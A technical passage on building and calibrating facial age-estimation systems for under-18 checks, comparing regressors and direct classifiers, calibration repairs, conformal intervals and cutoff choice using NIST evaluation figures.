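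A separate objection is that a regressor uses some of its network's limited capacity for distinctions such as 50 versus 60. The evidence is indirect. Gaul and colleagues trained one network on six collections together, and on several of them it was almost as accurate as networks trained on each alone. On mugshots, for example, its MAE was 3.26 years, against 3.16 for the network trained only on mugshots. They conclude that it had enough capacity for all six. When Athar and colleagues added public collections to their training data, MAE on the Aadhaar photographs rose from 2.94 to 3.47 years. They suspect a conflict between the different kinds of photographs. Neither team reports results for a network trained without older adults, which would test the objection directly.

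### Balancing the ages

According to *Artificial Intelligence as a Tool for Combating Child Labour*, the two failures that matter most for child protection are training on mostly adult faces and the collapse of accuracy among adolescents, around the legal working ages. Developers who cannot collect more photographs of minors can show the network the ones they have more often (sampling) or count errors on them more heavily during training (weighting).

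Gaul and colleagues tried both. For sampling, they divided the training images into 12 age groups and drew from each group equally often. Four of the groups cover ages below 16, so children under 16 made up a third of the images drawn, no matter how rare they were in the data. People aged 50 or over were all in one group and made up a twelfth. A developer can thus train a regressor less on telling 50 from 60 and still get numeric ages from it.

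Weighting multiplied each minor's loss by the square root of the ratio of adults to minors, which is three if there are nine adults per minor, and reduced each adult's loss. Weighting and sampling have similar effects on training on average, but networks learn from small batches of images. With weighting, many batches may contain few or no minors, and an occasional batch causes a large adjustment to the network. Sampling minors more often makes the batches more even, but it repeats the same few children, whose photographs the network may memorise.

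Gaul and colleagues conclude that sampling is superior to weighting, but their results show more clearly that the two should not be combined. They set each cutoff to catch 99% of minors on their main test set and measured precision, the share of flagged people who are minors. Adding weighting to sampling lowered precision from 57.0% to 54.7% in one configuration and from 59.7% to 58.3% in another. But in the only configuration where they tested each method alone, weighting reached 59.8%, sampling 58.2% and plain training 58.3%. On a harder set of blurred, dark and oddly posed faces, weighting and plain training both reached about 48.5%, and sampling reached 46.4%.

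They also tried focal loss, which reduces the weight of examples the network already gets right. With their setting, an image counts a hundredth as much as it otherwise would if the network gives its correct label a 90% probability, and a quarter as much at 50%. Focal loss didn't clearly help. They suspect that concentrating on difficult examples makes the network fit borderline cases and wrong labels.

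Regressors can use weighting too. *Beyond Homoscedasticity* (2026) weights ages inversely to their frequency, so a photograph from an age with 100 photographs counts ten times as much as one from an age with 1,000. It also smooths across neighbouring ages and trains separate outputs for the mean and the spread.

### Rounded, wrong and incomplete labels

People usually state their age rounded down, so someone aged 18 years and 11 months says 18. In *Age Estimation And Verification (AEV) Application Programming Interface (API)*, NIST's instructions for companies that submit software to its tests, Hanaoka, Ngan and Grother (2025) warn that an algorithm trained on such answers may underestimate age. If birthdays are spread evenly, the average shortfall is half a year, which a developer can add back. A direct classifier for 18 needs no such correction, because rounding an age down never changes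 whether it is under 18.

Subtracting the year of birth from the year of the photograph gives ages that are right on average, so they don't bias a regressor. But about half of the people with a calculated age of 18 had not yet had their birthday that year and were still 17 when the photograph was taken. The training data for a direct classifier would label them as adults.

An error in a recorded age shifts a regressor's target by the size of the error, but it changes a yes/no label only if it crosses the legal age. If the legal age is 18 and a clerk records a 17-year-old as 7, the regressor's target is wrong by ten years, but the yes/no label is still correct. If the clerk records 18 instead, the target is wrong by only one year, but the label is reversed. *Reg R-CNN* (2019), a paper on grading lesions in medical scans, similarly argues that regression should tolerate noisy labels better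 than classification when the classes lie on a continuous scale, because cross-entropy penalises every wrong class equally, however close it is to the right one.

That argument is weaker than it looks when the errors in age are small and random. If the errors follow a bell curve, the recorded ages still follow one, but it is slightly wider. Errors with a standard deviation of one year, for example, increase its standard deviation from 3 years to 3.16. Recorded ages and yes/no labels both lose information, and at the boundary a yes/no label still carries 64% as much as a recorded age.

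False declarations are different because people make them to cross a legal age. Suppose half of the people with certain cues are under 18, and a tenth of those minors have declared an age two years too high, so they are recorded as adults. A direct classifier learns a 0.45 probability that someone with these cues is under 18, instead of 0.50. An age regressor's mean estimate rises by only 0.1 years, which lowers the probability calculated from a three-year spread by about 0.01. An age regressor would therefore be the safer choice for data like Aadhaar's, where the labels are declared dates of birth.

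Athar and colleagues also changed their loss to limit the effect of wrong labels. Training starts with squared error and gradually moves to

1 − exp(−(*a* − *â*)²/(2 × 3²))

which is 0.39 for an error of three years and almost 1 for any error above ten. By the end, a 40-year mistake in a record has practically no influence. Genuine but unusual faces lose influence in the same way. For the ten people aged 15 to 28, the best estimate under the final loss is about 17, although their mean is 19, because the loss treats the 24-year-old and the 28-year-old almost as clerical errors. In another group, it could equally disregard the few minors who look 28.

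An experiment by Gaul and colleagues provides evidence against the idea that regression copes better with noise. Removing CACD2000, a dataset with unreliable ages, from the training data raised the precision of under-18 detection by about six percentage points when the network had only an age output. It lowered precision by about four points when the network also had an under-18 output. This may be because many of the wrong ages were still on the correct side of 18, so they introduced errors into the age output's training but gave the under-18 output useful examples. Adding age-balanced sampling restored the second network's lost precision.

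Some labels don't include an age. For example, a shop may know that a customer proved they were 18 or over without having kept their date of birth. A direct classifier can train on that customer's photograph, but a plain regressor can't, because it needs an exact age to compare with its estimate. An age-distribution model can use the photograph if its developers change the loss for such cases to the negative logarithm of the total probability at 18 and above. By the earlier calculation, such a label could be more than half as useful as an exact age if the customer looks about 19, but would be almost useless if they look 40.

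### The age gap

When training a classifier, developers can exclude people close to the legal age from the loss. The excluded range is called an age gap. Gaul and colleagues reasoned that someone aged 17 years and 11 months looks much like someone aged 18 years and one month, and that giving them opposite labels may hinder the network's training. They made the gap wider for higher legal ages because faces change faster in childhood. For a legal age of 18, it excludes recorded ages from 15 to 20. Developers need approximate ages to apply the gap, so they cannot use photographs of people known only to be adults.

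With a mean age of 18 and a standard deviation of three years, the gap from 15 to 21 discards 68% of the examples. Yet the yes/no labels of the remaining 32% carry 74% of the information in the full set of exact ages, compared with 64% for yes/no labels without a gap. This is because a person under 15 and a person over 21 provide stronger evidence about the mean than two people just on either side of 18. At a mean of 21, however, the gap reduces the information from 44% to 22%. These figures assume that the bell curve holds inside the gap, where there are no training examples to test it.

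An experiment by Gaul and colleagues shows how much depends on that assumption. Their full network has an age output and a yes/no under-18 output, which share features. They also trained a network with the same settings but only the under-18 output. With the gap, the full network worked, but the single-output network separated minors from adults so badly that no cutoff gave a recall above 0.92. At least 8% of minors therefore passed as adults, whatever the cutoff. Without the gap, the single-output network performed about as well as the full one on the main test set, but on the harder set its precision was 43.9%, against 51.2% for the full network.

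The likely explanation is that the single-output network never trained on anyone aged 15 to 17. It could separate children under 15 from adults of 21 and over by childlike proportions that many 16-year-olds no longer have, and its loss never penalized it for scoring those 16-year-olds as adults. In the full network, the age output still trained on every photograph of people aged 15 to 20, so the shared features had to distinguish 16-year-olds from 19-year-olds. The under-18 output could use those features even though its own loss skipped ages 15 to 20.

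The ceiling of 0.92 is odd, because a service can normally catch more minors by refusing more people, and can catch them all by refusing everyone. Gaul and colleagues don't explain it. The network may have given many minors and adults exactly the same extreme score, so that no cutoff could catch those minors without refusing everyone.

Even with shared features, the gap had mixed effects at 18. Gaul and colleagues report them as F2, a score between 0 and 1 that combines precision and recall and gives recall more weight. In their final version of the network, the gap lowered F2 from 0.869 to 0.857 on the main test set and raised it from 0.809 to 0.833 on the harder one. In another version, a two-year gap lowered F2 on the harder set from 0.813 to 0.778, while a three-year gap raised it to 0.819. This uneven pattern suggests that some of the differences are chance variation between training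 runs. Gaul and colleagues report the single-output test for only one gap setting, so a narrower gap might have worked there. Until someone tests that, a developer training a direct classifier on its own has good reason to keep the 15- to 20-year-olds in the loss.

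## Calibrating the probability of being under age

A direct classifier's score can differ from the share of minors among the people who receive it. A service that accepts everyone who scores below 0.10 therefore has to check what share of the people who score about 0.10 are minors.

### Testing the scores

To draw a reliability diagram, a developer takes people with verified ages whose photographs played no part in training, groups them by score, and plots the share of minors in each group against the group's average score. If the model is calibrated, the points lie on the diagonal. An invented test of 10,000 people might give these results:

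| Score for being under 18 | People | Average score | Share who are minors | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.05 | 8,000 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 |
| 0.05 to 0.15 | 1,000 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| 0.15 to 0.50 | 400 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Above 0.50 | 600 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.03 |

The expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number, the average gap weighted by group size:

ECE = Σ (*n*/*N*) × |share of minors − average score|

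Here *n* is the number of people in a group and *N* the number in the whole test. In the example, a cutoff of 0.10 falls in the second row, where minors are twice as common as the scores indicate. The ECE is still only 0.014 because 80% of the people are obvious adults. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) also defines a maximum calibration error for high-risk uses. It is the largest gap in any group, 0.10 in this case, though a group with very few people can produce a large gap by chance.

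The measured calibration error also depends on how the scores are grouped. Liu (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, uses ten bins of equal width and warns that such bins give a biased ECE in small samples. These bins would also group all scores below 0.10 together, so a service whose cutoff is 0.02 or 0.05 couldn't use them to check calibration near that cutoff.

A useless model can have an ECE of zero. In the example, 9.5% of the people are minors, so a program that gave everyone a score of 0.095 would be perfectly calibrated but wouldn't distinguish minors from adults. The Brier score reflects both calibration and how well the scores separate the two groups. It is the average of (*s* − *y*)², where *y* is 1 for a minor and 0 for an adult, and lower is better. The constant program scores 0.086, while the model in the table scores about 0.036 if everyone in a row has the row's average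 score.

The log score is the cross-entropy loss measured on new people, and it penalizes confident mistakes much more than the Brier score does. When a minor's estimated probability of being under age drops from 0.01 to 0.001, the log penalty rises from 4.6 to 6.9, while the Brier penalty only rises from 0.980 to 0.998. A service with a strict cutoff should track the log score, because its false accepts are minors with very low estimated probabilities.

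### Testing near the legal age and within groups

Since easy cases dominate the overall figures, a developer should also check calibration separately for people close to the legal age. The developer should select these people by the model's output, for example everyone with an estimated age between 16 and 25, or a score between 0.02 and 0.30, because selecting them by actual age gives a misleading result. People who resemble face A, from the earlier example, have a mean age of 21 with a spread of two years, and 6.7% of them are under 18. Keeping only those who are really 15 to 20 removes about half of the group, nearly all of them adults, and minors make up 13% of the rest. A perfectly calibrated score of 0.067 would then seem to be half of what it should be.

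Such a test needs a large sample. Among 100 people who each have a true 5% chance of being under 18, there will usually be between one and nine minors, so a sample of that size can't distinguish a good score from one that is wrong by half.

Errors can also cancel out between demographic groups. Suppose that 15% of the females and 5% of the males who score 0.10 are minors. If the two groups are equally large, the overall diagram shows perfect calibration at that score. Athar and colleagues report a mean absolute error (MAE) of 2.79 years for males and 3.10 for females, with the largest differences between ages 15 and 20. If actual ages are normally distributed around the estimate, with a spread that matches those errors, a male with an estimated age of 25 has a 2.3% chance of being under 18 and a female has a 3.6% chance, so a single calibration curve fitted to everyone would be wrong for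 both.

Gaul and colleagues break down their results by ethnicity, as estimated by another program. At one cutoff applied to both groups, 61% of the white people their network flagged as under 18 were minors, compared with 24% of the Black people. The gap could come from miscalibrated scores, but it could also arise because most of the Black subjects came from collections of adult photographs. When minors are rare in a group, a larger share of the flagged people will be adults even if the scores are right. A reliability diagram for each group would separate the two explanations, but they report results only at fixed cutoffs.

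### What goes wrong in each design

Direct classifiers tend to be overconfident. Guo and colleagues compared an old 5-layer network with a 110-layer one on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs of 100 kinds of object. The larger network was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy, while the smaller network's confidence matched its accuracy. They trace the overconfidence to late in training, when a large network that already classifies almost every training example correctly can still reduce its loss by making its scores more extreme. In one of their training runs, the error on new images fell from 29% to 27% while the log score got worse. So a developer who keeps the version with the best accuracy at 18 may keep one with worse probabilities. Both networks are now old, so newer ones need to be tested separately.

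If rebalancing makes minors more common in the training data than among users, the scores for being under 18 come out too high. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026), a review of SMOTE and related rebalancing methods, describes studies in which rebalancing made clinical risk models strongly overestimate the probability of the rarer outcome. Rebalancing did not help the models rank patients, and moving the cutoff would have balanced the two kinds of error just as well. *Tipping the Balance* (2026), which re-evaluates published clinical prediction tasks, advises against routine rebalancing when the aim is a calibrated probability.

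Liu measured how much rebalancing harms calibration on five public tabular datasets, using models built from decision trees. The average ECE was 0.052 without rebalancing, 0.058 with weighted losses, 0.064 with repeated examples from the rarer class, and 0.186 after discarding examples from the more common class. In the worst case, discarding left only about 50 training examples, and the ECE rose from 0.008 to 0.395. A model trained on any 50 balanced examples did equally badly, so most of that error came from the lack of data. None of these were image models, but the comparison suggests that a developer with too few examples of minors should not compensate by discarding examples of adults.

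Focal loss distorts scores differently, by pulling them towards 0.5. The version that Gaul and colleagues tested multiplies a minor's cross-entropy loss by (1 − *s*)² and an adult's by *s*². For people with a 10% chance of being under 18, the average loss is lowest at a score of 0.31, and for people with a 2.4% chance it is lowest at 0.20. This distortion may partly offset a network's overconfidence, but the remaining error can only be found by testing.

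An age gap also changes the target. With a gap from 15 to 20, the loss covers only people under 15 and people 21 or over, so a direct classifier learns the share of under-15s among those two groups. For cues with a mean age of 21 and a spread of three years, that share is 4%, although 16% of people with those cues are under 18.

A plain age regressor doesn't output a probability whose calibration could be tested. SwinAge, for example, returns only an age estimate. Athar and colleagues chose its 2.9-year band by finding the margin that gave 1% false accepts on their test photographs, and they acknowledge that this setting has not been independently validated.

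A Gaussian model gives a probability, but its spread is often too narrow, because a network fits its training examples more closely than new ones. *A practical artificial intelligence framework for legal age estimation* (Venema, De Luca and colleagues, 2026) trained an age regressor on CT scans of the collarbone. Its average error was 0.49 years on the training scans and 1.55 years on new ones. A spread fitted to the training errors would be about a third of the right width. Someone with an estimated age of 21 would seem to have practically no chance of being under 18, but the errors on new scans imply a chance of about 6%.

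Foitos and colleagues' networks have a similar mismatch. They typically predict a spread of 4.2 years, which represents only disagreement between human raters. Their best network had an MAE of 8.0 years, which corresponds to a spread of about ten years if the errors are normal. At an estimated age of 25, the narrower spread gives a 5% chance of being under 18, and the wider one gives 24%. Foitos and colleagues also estimate the network's own uncertainty, which a service should add to the raters' disagreement. For one method, the combined spread is about 7.3 years, still less than the 10.4 years implied by that method's errors.

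Sometimes the spread isn't meant to be a standard deviation. David, Novikov and colleagues (2024), in *JAM*, describe a commercial model whose loss includes a direct penalty on the spread and another on the squared error divided by the squared spread. Leaving aside a small constant, the loss is lowest when the spread is proportional to the two-thirds power of the typical error. A blurred face with twice the error of a sharp one therefore gets a spread only 59% wider. David and colleagues rescale these outputs before using them.

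### Repairing the scores

Every repair starts with a calibration set of people with verified ages, separate from both the training data and the final test data. The developer leaves the network unchanged and uses this set to learn a rule for converting the network's output into a probability.

*Platt scaling* works on the raw output *z*, which for a score *s* is log(*s*/(1 − *s*)). It fits two constants, *a* and *b*, by minimizing the log score on the calibration set, and returns

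*q* = 1/(1 + exp(−(*az* + *b*)))

Suppose a network is so overconfident that the best fit is *a* = 0.5 and *b* = 0. Calibration then raises a score of 0.02 to 0.125, so a service with a cutoff of 0.10 would refuse a person it would have accepted on the original score.

*Temperature scaling* uses only one constant. It divides the network's output by a positive number *T*, as *Expectation consistency for calibration of neural networks* (2023) describes, so *T* = 2 has the same effect as *a* = 0.5. Guo and colleagues found this surprisingly effective on most of their datasets, which had many classes. It has a serious weakness for yes/no scores because it can never change a score of 0.5. In the earlier example of a developer who counts each minor's loss three times, a true chance of 10% gives a score of 0.25, and a chance of 50% gives 0.75. Platt scaling corrects both scores exactly, with *a*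 = 1 and *b* = −log 3. A temperature of 0.5 brings 0.25 back to 0.10, but it moves 0.75 to 0.90 instead of 0.50.

Temperature scaling needs more care when the model outputs a probability for each year of age. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) notes that temperature scaling doesn't affect classification accuracy, because the most likely class stays the same. But it does change the total probability of ages below 18, which the decision at 18 depends on. If the distribution is roughly a bell curve, *T* = 4 doubles its standard deviation. As *T* grows, all 102 ages approach equal probability, so everyone's probability of being under 18 approaches 18/102, or about 0.18. The developer should therefore choose *T* by the log score of the under-18 total, and check that total in a reliability diagram.

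*Isotonic regression* assumes only that a higher score never means a lower probability. The developer sorts the calibration set by score and merges neighbouring groups wherever the share of minors goes down instead of up. If three equally large groups with scores of 0.02, 0.05 and 0.10 contain 3%, 8% and 6% minors, the last two merge at 7%. The resulting step function can follow distortions that Platt scaling cannot. But the method needs more data, and everyone on the same step gets the same probability, so no cutoff can separate them. The lowest step can be exactly zero just because the calibration set contained no minors with such low scores.

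A developer can calibrate an age regressor by measuring the fraction of people at each estimated age who are under 18. If 2,000 people in the calibration set have estimates between 21 and 22, and 160 of them are minors, a new person with an estimate in that range gets a 0.08 probability of being under 18. The developer can smooth the counts with a logistic curve, which amounts to Platt scaling with the estimated age in place of *z*. This calibration also corrects for the tendency to overestimate young people's ages, because if many 16-year-olds have estimates of 22, the measured fraction of minors at 22 will be high. But two people with the same estimate still get the same probability, even if one photograph is much blurrier than the other.

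The simplest repair for a Gaussian model is to multiply every spread by a constant *k*. The value that minimizes the Gaussian loss on the calibration set satisfies

*k*² = average of ((*a* − *m*)/*σ*)²

where *a* is now the actual age again. If errors are typically twice as large as the predicted spread, *k* is 2, and a person with a mean of 25 and a spread of three years goes from a 1% to a 12% chance of being under 18. The average covers everyone in the calibration set, so a *k* dominated by 50-year-olds may be wrong at 20. David and colleagues avoid this by fitting separate factors for each five-year band of estimated age, on data that mirror the ages of real users. They choose the factors to reach a target false accept rate, though, which gives a usable decision rule rather than a calibrated probability.

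Recalibrating after rebalancing helped in Liu's experiments. Models trained with SMOTE, which creates artificial examples of the rarer class by blending real ones, had an ECE of 0.061. Platt scaling reduced it to 0.021 and isotonic regression to 0.025. Both are better than the 0.052 of the models trained without rebalancing, but Liu did not recalibrate those, so the comparison doesn't show that rebalancing and then recalibrating is better than recalibrating alone. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* cites simulations in which recalibration could not always correct the miscalibration caused by rebalancing. A developer who needs probabilities is therefore safer rebalancing only if it clearly improves the ranking of people near 18.

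### The hand-image study

In their August 2026 study of hand photographs, Bovo and colleagues calculate a probability of adulthood from each Gaussian output and call it calibrated, but they report no test of this. They used a Meta Quest 3 headset to photograph the backs of the hands of 436 people aged 10 to 67, 200 of them minors, under varied lighting. The best of their four networks for this purpose had an MAE of 5.78 years. With the threshold set at a 92.3% probability of adulthood, it accepted 6% of the photographs of 16- and 17-year-olds and rejected 52% of the adults' photographs. At 96%, it accepted no minors and rejected 63% of the adults' photographs.

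They argue that the Gaussian loss encourages calibration. The loss does reward calibrated spreads, but the networks were trained on only about 300 people, and overfitting would make the spreads too narrow. Their network gives a spread for every photograph, but they report no comparison of those spreads with the actual errors, and no reliability diagram, ECE or Brier score.

The published error rates allow one rough check of calibration. Some photographs pass when the system requires a 77.5% probability of adulthood but fail when it requires 92.3%, so their calculated probability of showing a minor is between 7.7% and 22.5%. The actual share of minors among these photographs, calculated from the acceptance rates and the size of each age group, was about 24%, slightly above that range. The test set contained only 66 people, so the difference could be due to chance.

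It could also come from the weighting. Bovo and colleagues gave more weight to photographs from rarer ages. The 200 minors in their data span eight years of age and the 236 adults span fifty, so the typical minor counted for less in training than the typical adult. That would lower the calculated probability of being under 18.

They also averaged the probabilities from four photographs of the same person. At the 92.3% setting, the share of 16- and 17-year-olds accepted fell from 6% to zero, while the share of adults accepted stayed at 48%. This is useful for the decision, but the average is a new score and would need its own calibration test.

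### Intervals with a coverage guarantee

Conformal prediction turns an estimate into an interval that should contain the true age a chosen share of the time, without assuming that errors follow a bell curve. Venema and colleagues applied it to their collarbone scans. In a validation set of 184 people, they found that 90% of the absolute errors were no larger than 2.97 years. Subtracting 2.97 years from a new estimate gives a minimum age, and the system treats a person as an adult only if that minimum is above 18. European forensic protocols recommend basing the decision on such a minimum age.

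At the 90% level, one of the 38 minors in the test was given a minimum age above 18, and the system recognised 62% of the adults. At 95%, the margin grew to 3.72 years, no minor passed, and the system recognised 52% of the adults. With only 38 minors in the test, the true false accept rate could still be as high as about 7.6%.

The guarantee does not apply to minors separately. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) describes it as marginal, meaning that it holds on average over everyone. In a test set like Venema and colleagues', with 194 adults and 38 minors, coverage of 94% for the adults and only 70% for the minors would still average 90%. Their model tends to overestimate younger people's ages, which can let minors pass as adults. A developer could compute the errors on minors alone, but would need data from many more minors.

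The guarantee also requires that new people come from the same population as the calibration set, as *Conformal uncertainty quantification to evaluate predictive fairness of foundation AI model* (2025), a paper on skin lesions, states in its set-up. Venema and colleagues used scans of dead bodies, but their system is intended for living people. They also based the intervals on errors from the validation set they had used to select the model. The MAE was 1.34 years on that set and 1.55 on the test set, so the intervals are probably somewhat too narrow. Their results show how many people the system classified correctly at each level, but not whether the intervals reached their stated coverage.

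### When the mix of ages changes

A calibrated score can become wrong when the proportion of minors changes, even if the network stays the same. Suppose a developer calibrates a direct classifier on a set in which half the people are minors, and a service then uses it on people of whom 5% are minors. Of 100 people in the calibration set who score 0.30, 30 are minors and 70 are adults. The calibration set has one minor for each adult, but the service has one for every 19 adults. For the same 70 adults, the service would therefore have only 30/19, or about 1.6, minors with that score, so the correct probability is 1.6/71.6, or about 0.022.

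In general, with *π* as the old share of minors and *π*′ as the new one, the correction multiplies the odds:

*q*/(1 − *q*) = *s*/(1 − *s*) × [*π*′/(1 − *π*′)] / [*π*/(1 − *π*)]

For the example this is 0.429 × 0.0526 = 0.0226, which again gives a probability of about 0.022. With a cutoff of 0.10, the service would refuse this person on the uncorrected score but accept them on the corrected one. If the shares changed in the opposite direction, someone with a score of 0.022 would have a 30% chance of being under age.

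The formula assumes that only the share of minors has changed, not the mix of people within that group. Suppose the share of minors stays the same, but 17-year-olds become twice as common among those checked and younger children become rarer. This could easily happen at a service that mainly attracts older teenagers. The yes/no correction then changes nothing, because *π*′ equals *π*.

An age-distribution model can handle this case. The service multiplies the probability of each age by that age's new share divided by its old share, then rescales the results to add up to 1. For example, a model might give age 17 a probability of 0.20 and adult ages a total of 0.80. If 17-year-olds become twice as common relative to each adult age, the weights become 0.40 and 0.80, and the probability of being under 18 rises from 0.20 to 0.33.

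A direct classifier returns the same score of 0.20 for a person whose distribution has 0.20 at age 17 and a person whose distribution has 0.20 at age 12. If 17-year-olds have gone from a fifth of all minors to two fifths, the share at every other age below 18 has fallen by a quarter. The first person's probability of being under age should then rise to 0.33, and the second person's should fall to 0.16. A formula applied only to the score can't make both corrections because it gives both people the same result.

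The developer of a direct classifier has a partial remedy if the calibration set includes exact ages. They can give each 17-year-old a weight of 2 and each younger child a weight of 0.75, then refit the Platt or isotonic curve. If the two kinds of people in the example were equally common, everyone with a score of 0.20 would now get 0.26, which is calibrated on average but too low for the first kind and too high for the second. The same procedure works for a regressor's frequency curve, with the same loss of detail.

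Age-balanced sampling creates this problem during training. Gaul and colleagues drew children under 4 as often as those aged 12 to 15, which changed the mix of ages among minors as well as the share of minors. Correcting the under-18 output for the overall share cannot fully undo the change in mix, but correcting the age distribution age by age can in principle. Similarly, Liu found that the formula for a changed share of the rarer class corrected models trained on fewer common examples, but not models trained with SMOTE, because the artificial examples had changed what the rarer class looked like.

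Age-by-age reweighting requires the model's probability for each single age to be accurate, which is harder to achieve than an accurate total probability for ages below 18. It also requires 17-year-olds at the new service to look like 17-year-olds in the old data. If the new photographs are darker or come from worse cameras, reweighting by age will not help, and the service needs a new calibration set.

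A service also has to know the ages of the people it checks. Declared ages are unreliable for people under the legal age, who matter most here. A service that asks for documents only from people it has refused learns only that group's ages, and the group is likely to be younger than the people it accepts. To measure the actual mix of ages, it would have to verify the ages of a random sample of all applicants.

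## Choosing the cutoff

A service with calibrated probabilities still has to decide how much risk of admitting a minor it will accept. It expresses that decision as a probability cutoff for a direct classifier or an age cutoff for an age regressor.

### From costs to a probability

The rule derived earlier was to accept a person when *p* < *R*/(*R* + *F*), where *p* is the probability that the person is under age, *R* is how bad a false refusal is and *F* is how bad a false accept is. If a service considers a false accept 99 times as bad as a false refusal, its cutoff is 1/(1 + 99), or 1%.

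Suppose a service considers admitting one minor 99 times as bad as turning away one adult. Among 100 people who each have a 1% chance of being under 18, there are on average one minor and 99 adults. Accepting everyone admits the minor and refusing everyone turns away the 99 adults, so the two choices are equally bad. Accepting is therefore better when the chance is below 1%, and refusing is better when it is above.

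Few services can put a number on the harm of admitting a minor or of refusing an adult, but every cutoff implies a ratio between the two. A cutoff of 5% implies that admitting a minor is 19 times as harmful as refusing an adult, and a cutoff of 0.1% implies 999 times. Someone who cannot name a ratio in advance may still be able to judge whether stopping one minor justifies turning away 19 adults. That depends on what happens to the adults. If they can show a document within a minute, a false refusal does little harm. If many of them have no document or give up, it does more, and the cutoff should rise.

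A direct classifier and an age-distribution model both give a probability to compare with this cutoff, but the developer of a plain age regressor has to find the estimated age at which the risk falls to the chosen level.

### The risk behind a challenge age

The buffer is the difference between the challenge age and the legal age. Hanaoka and colleagues describe a seven-year buffer as conventional for a legal age of 18, which gives a challenge age of 25. British shops commonly follow the same policy without software, asking for identification from customers who look younger than 25.

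Under the earlier bell-curve assumption, a challenge age *c* is equivalent to a probability cutoff of Φ((18 − *c*)/*σ*), where *σ* is the spread. A service therefore needs *c* = 18 + 2.33*σ* if it accepts a 1% risk, or *c* = 18 + 1.64*σ* if it accepts 5%.

| Spread | Risk at a challenge age of 25 | Cost ratio this implies | Challenge age for a 1% risk | Challenge age for a 5% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
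| 2 years | 0.02% | about 4,300 to one | 22.7 | 21.3 |
| 3 years | 1% | about 100 to one | 25.0 | 22.9 |
| 4 years | 4% | 24 to one | 27.3 | 24.6 |
| 5 years | 8% | 11 to one | 29.6 | 26.2 |

A service that applies a challenge age of 25 to every photograph therefore treats admitting a minor as about 100 times as bad as refusing an adult when the spread of the age estimate is three years, but only 11 times as bad when it is five. A direct classifier with a cutoff of 1% avoids this inconsistency, provided that its scores are calibrated for poor images as well as clear ones.

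The type of photograph can greatly affect how many minors an algorithm accepts. In the August 2025 edition of NIST's report, which covers 33 algorithms, Hanaoka and colleagues compare portraits taken in immigration offices ("application" photographs) with webcam pictures taken at border crossings, where lighting is worse and heads are often turned. With a cutoff of 25, Yoti's newest algorithm in that edition accepted 0.8% of males aged 14 to 17 on application photographs and 7.7% on border photographs. For females the rate rose from 5.6% to 19.7%. The rates for Regula's algorithm rose by fewer percentage points, from 0.3% to 1.1% for males and from 1.2% to 3.9% for females. A few algorithms, including Unissey's, accepted fewer minors on the border photographs, so worse pictures don't always produce more false accepts.

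Error rates at a given cutoff can vary as much between groups of people as between photographs. At the same cutoff, one of Innovatrics' algorithms accepted about 17% of 17-year-old females born in East Africa and none of the 17-year-old males born in Eastern Europe.

A service with a plain regressor can reduce the problem by measuring image quality separately and using a higher challenge age for poor photographs, for example 30 for blurred ones and 25 for sharp ones. This is a rough substitute for estimating the spread of possible ages for each image.

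### Risk at the cutoff and the false accept rate

A probability cutoff of 1% doesn't produce a false accept rate of 1%. Suppose 500 of a service's 10,000 applicants are minors, and the service accepts the 8,000 people whose probability of being under 18 is below 1%. If their average probability is 0.2%, they include about 16 minors. The service has then accepted about 16 of the 500 minors who applied, which is a false accept rate of 3.2%.

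If a rule or contract caps the false accept rate, the developer can find the cutoff by running the model on minors with verified ages and adjusting the cutoff until no more than the permitted share pass. This works for both designs and doesn't require calibrated scores, but it does require many minors close to the legal age. Even if none of 300 tested 17-year-olds passes, the true rate could still be about 1%.

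If minors become rarer among applicants, the cost rule lets the service accept more of the people who look young, because a smaller share of them are minors, but a cap on the false accept rate leaves the cutoff unchanged.

NIST's figures allow a rough check of the risk at a challenge age without assuming a bell curve. For each age, the share of people accepted at a cutoff of 25 minus the share accepted at 28 is the share whose estimates fall between the two. In a population with equal numbers of people at every age from 14 to 71, the sum of these shares for minors divided by the sum for all ages is the proportion of minors among everyone estimated in that range. This proportion varies widely between algorithms, from about 0.9% for Regula's to 2.9% for Yoti's newest one in the 2025 edition and 15% for Viante's.

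The risk also depends on who uses the service. If each age below 18 were five times as common as each adult age, the proportion for Regula's algorithm would rise from 0.9% to about 4.3%. So a challenge age that works for a wine merchant may be too low for a video game popular with teenagers.

### NIST's measurements in 2024

In May 2024, Hanaoka and colleagues calculated the challenge age that each of six algorithms needed to keep false accepts of 17-year-olds below a given rate on application photographs:

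| Algorithm | Below 10% | Below 5% | Below 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incode | 23 | 25 | 29 |
| ROC | 26 | 27 | 30 |
| Dermalog | 26 | 28 | 32 |
| Yoti | 26 | 28 | 32 |
| Unissey | 27 | 29 | 32 |
| Neurotechnology | 28 | 30 | 33 |

At the conventional cutoff of 25, only Incode's algorithm had an error rate below 5%, and none of the six was below 1%. Reducing the rate from 10% to 5% meant raising the cutoff by one or two years, but reducing it from 5% to 1% meant raising it by another three or four.

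A developer who had calculated the buffer from the mean absolute error (MAE) would have set it too low. Incode's MAE for people aged 14 to 17 was 1.8 years for males and 2.6 for females, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 2.8 years if the errors are normally distributed. Reducing the share of underage people who pass from 10% to 1% would then require raising the cutoff by about three years, but in NIST's data it required six. Large overestimates are probably more common than a single normal distribution would predict because the photographs show people of both sexes from six regions, and the algorithm misjudges these groups' ages by different amounts.

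Hanaoka and colleagues also combine the false accept rates for different ages into one weighted average, which they call "ineffectiveness". The weights are meant to reflect how likely people of each age are to try to get past the check, and the worked example assumes that 60% of 17-year-olds would try but only 1.1% of 13-year-olds. However, the printed formula gives younger children more weight. The published averages for a cutoff of 25 match this formula for all six algorithms, so a 14-year-old counts about 20 times as much as a 17-year-old. ROC's published average is 3.0%, but the intended weights would give about 8.5%. A service should therefore use NIST's rates for single ages, rather than this average, to set its cutoff.

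### Progress since then

NIST's evaluation is still open, and companies have submitted many more algorithms. The figures for November 2026 come from Biometric Update's *NIST age estimation results show why rankings change by use case* (2026), which analyses the results NIST published on 6 November. The table gives the lowest share of under-age people that any algorithm accepted on border photographs, with a legal age of 18 and a cutoff of 25.

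| Results | Lowest rate, males | Lowest rate, females |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 6.5% (Incode) | 10.6% (Unissey) |
| August 2025 | 0.5% (Idemia) | 1.3% (Idemia) |
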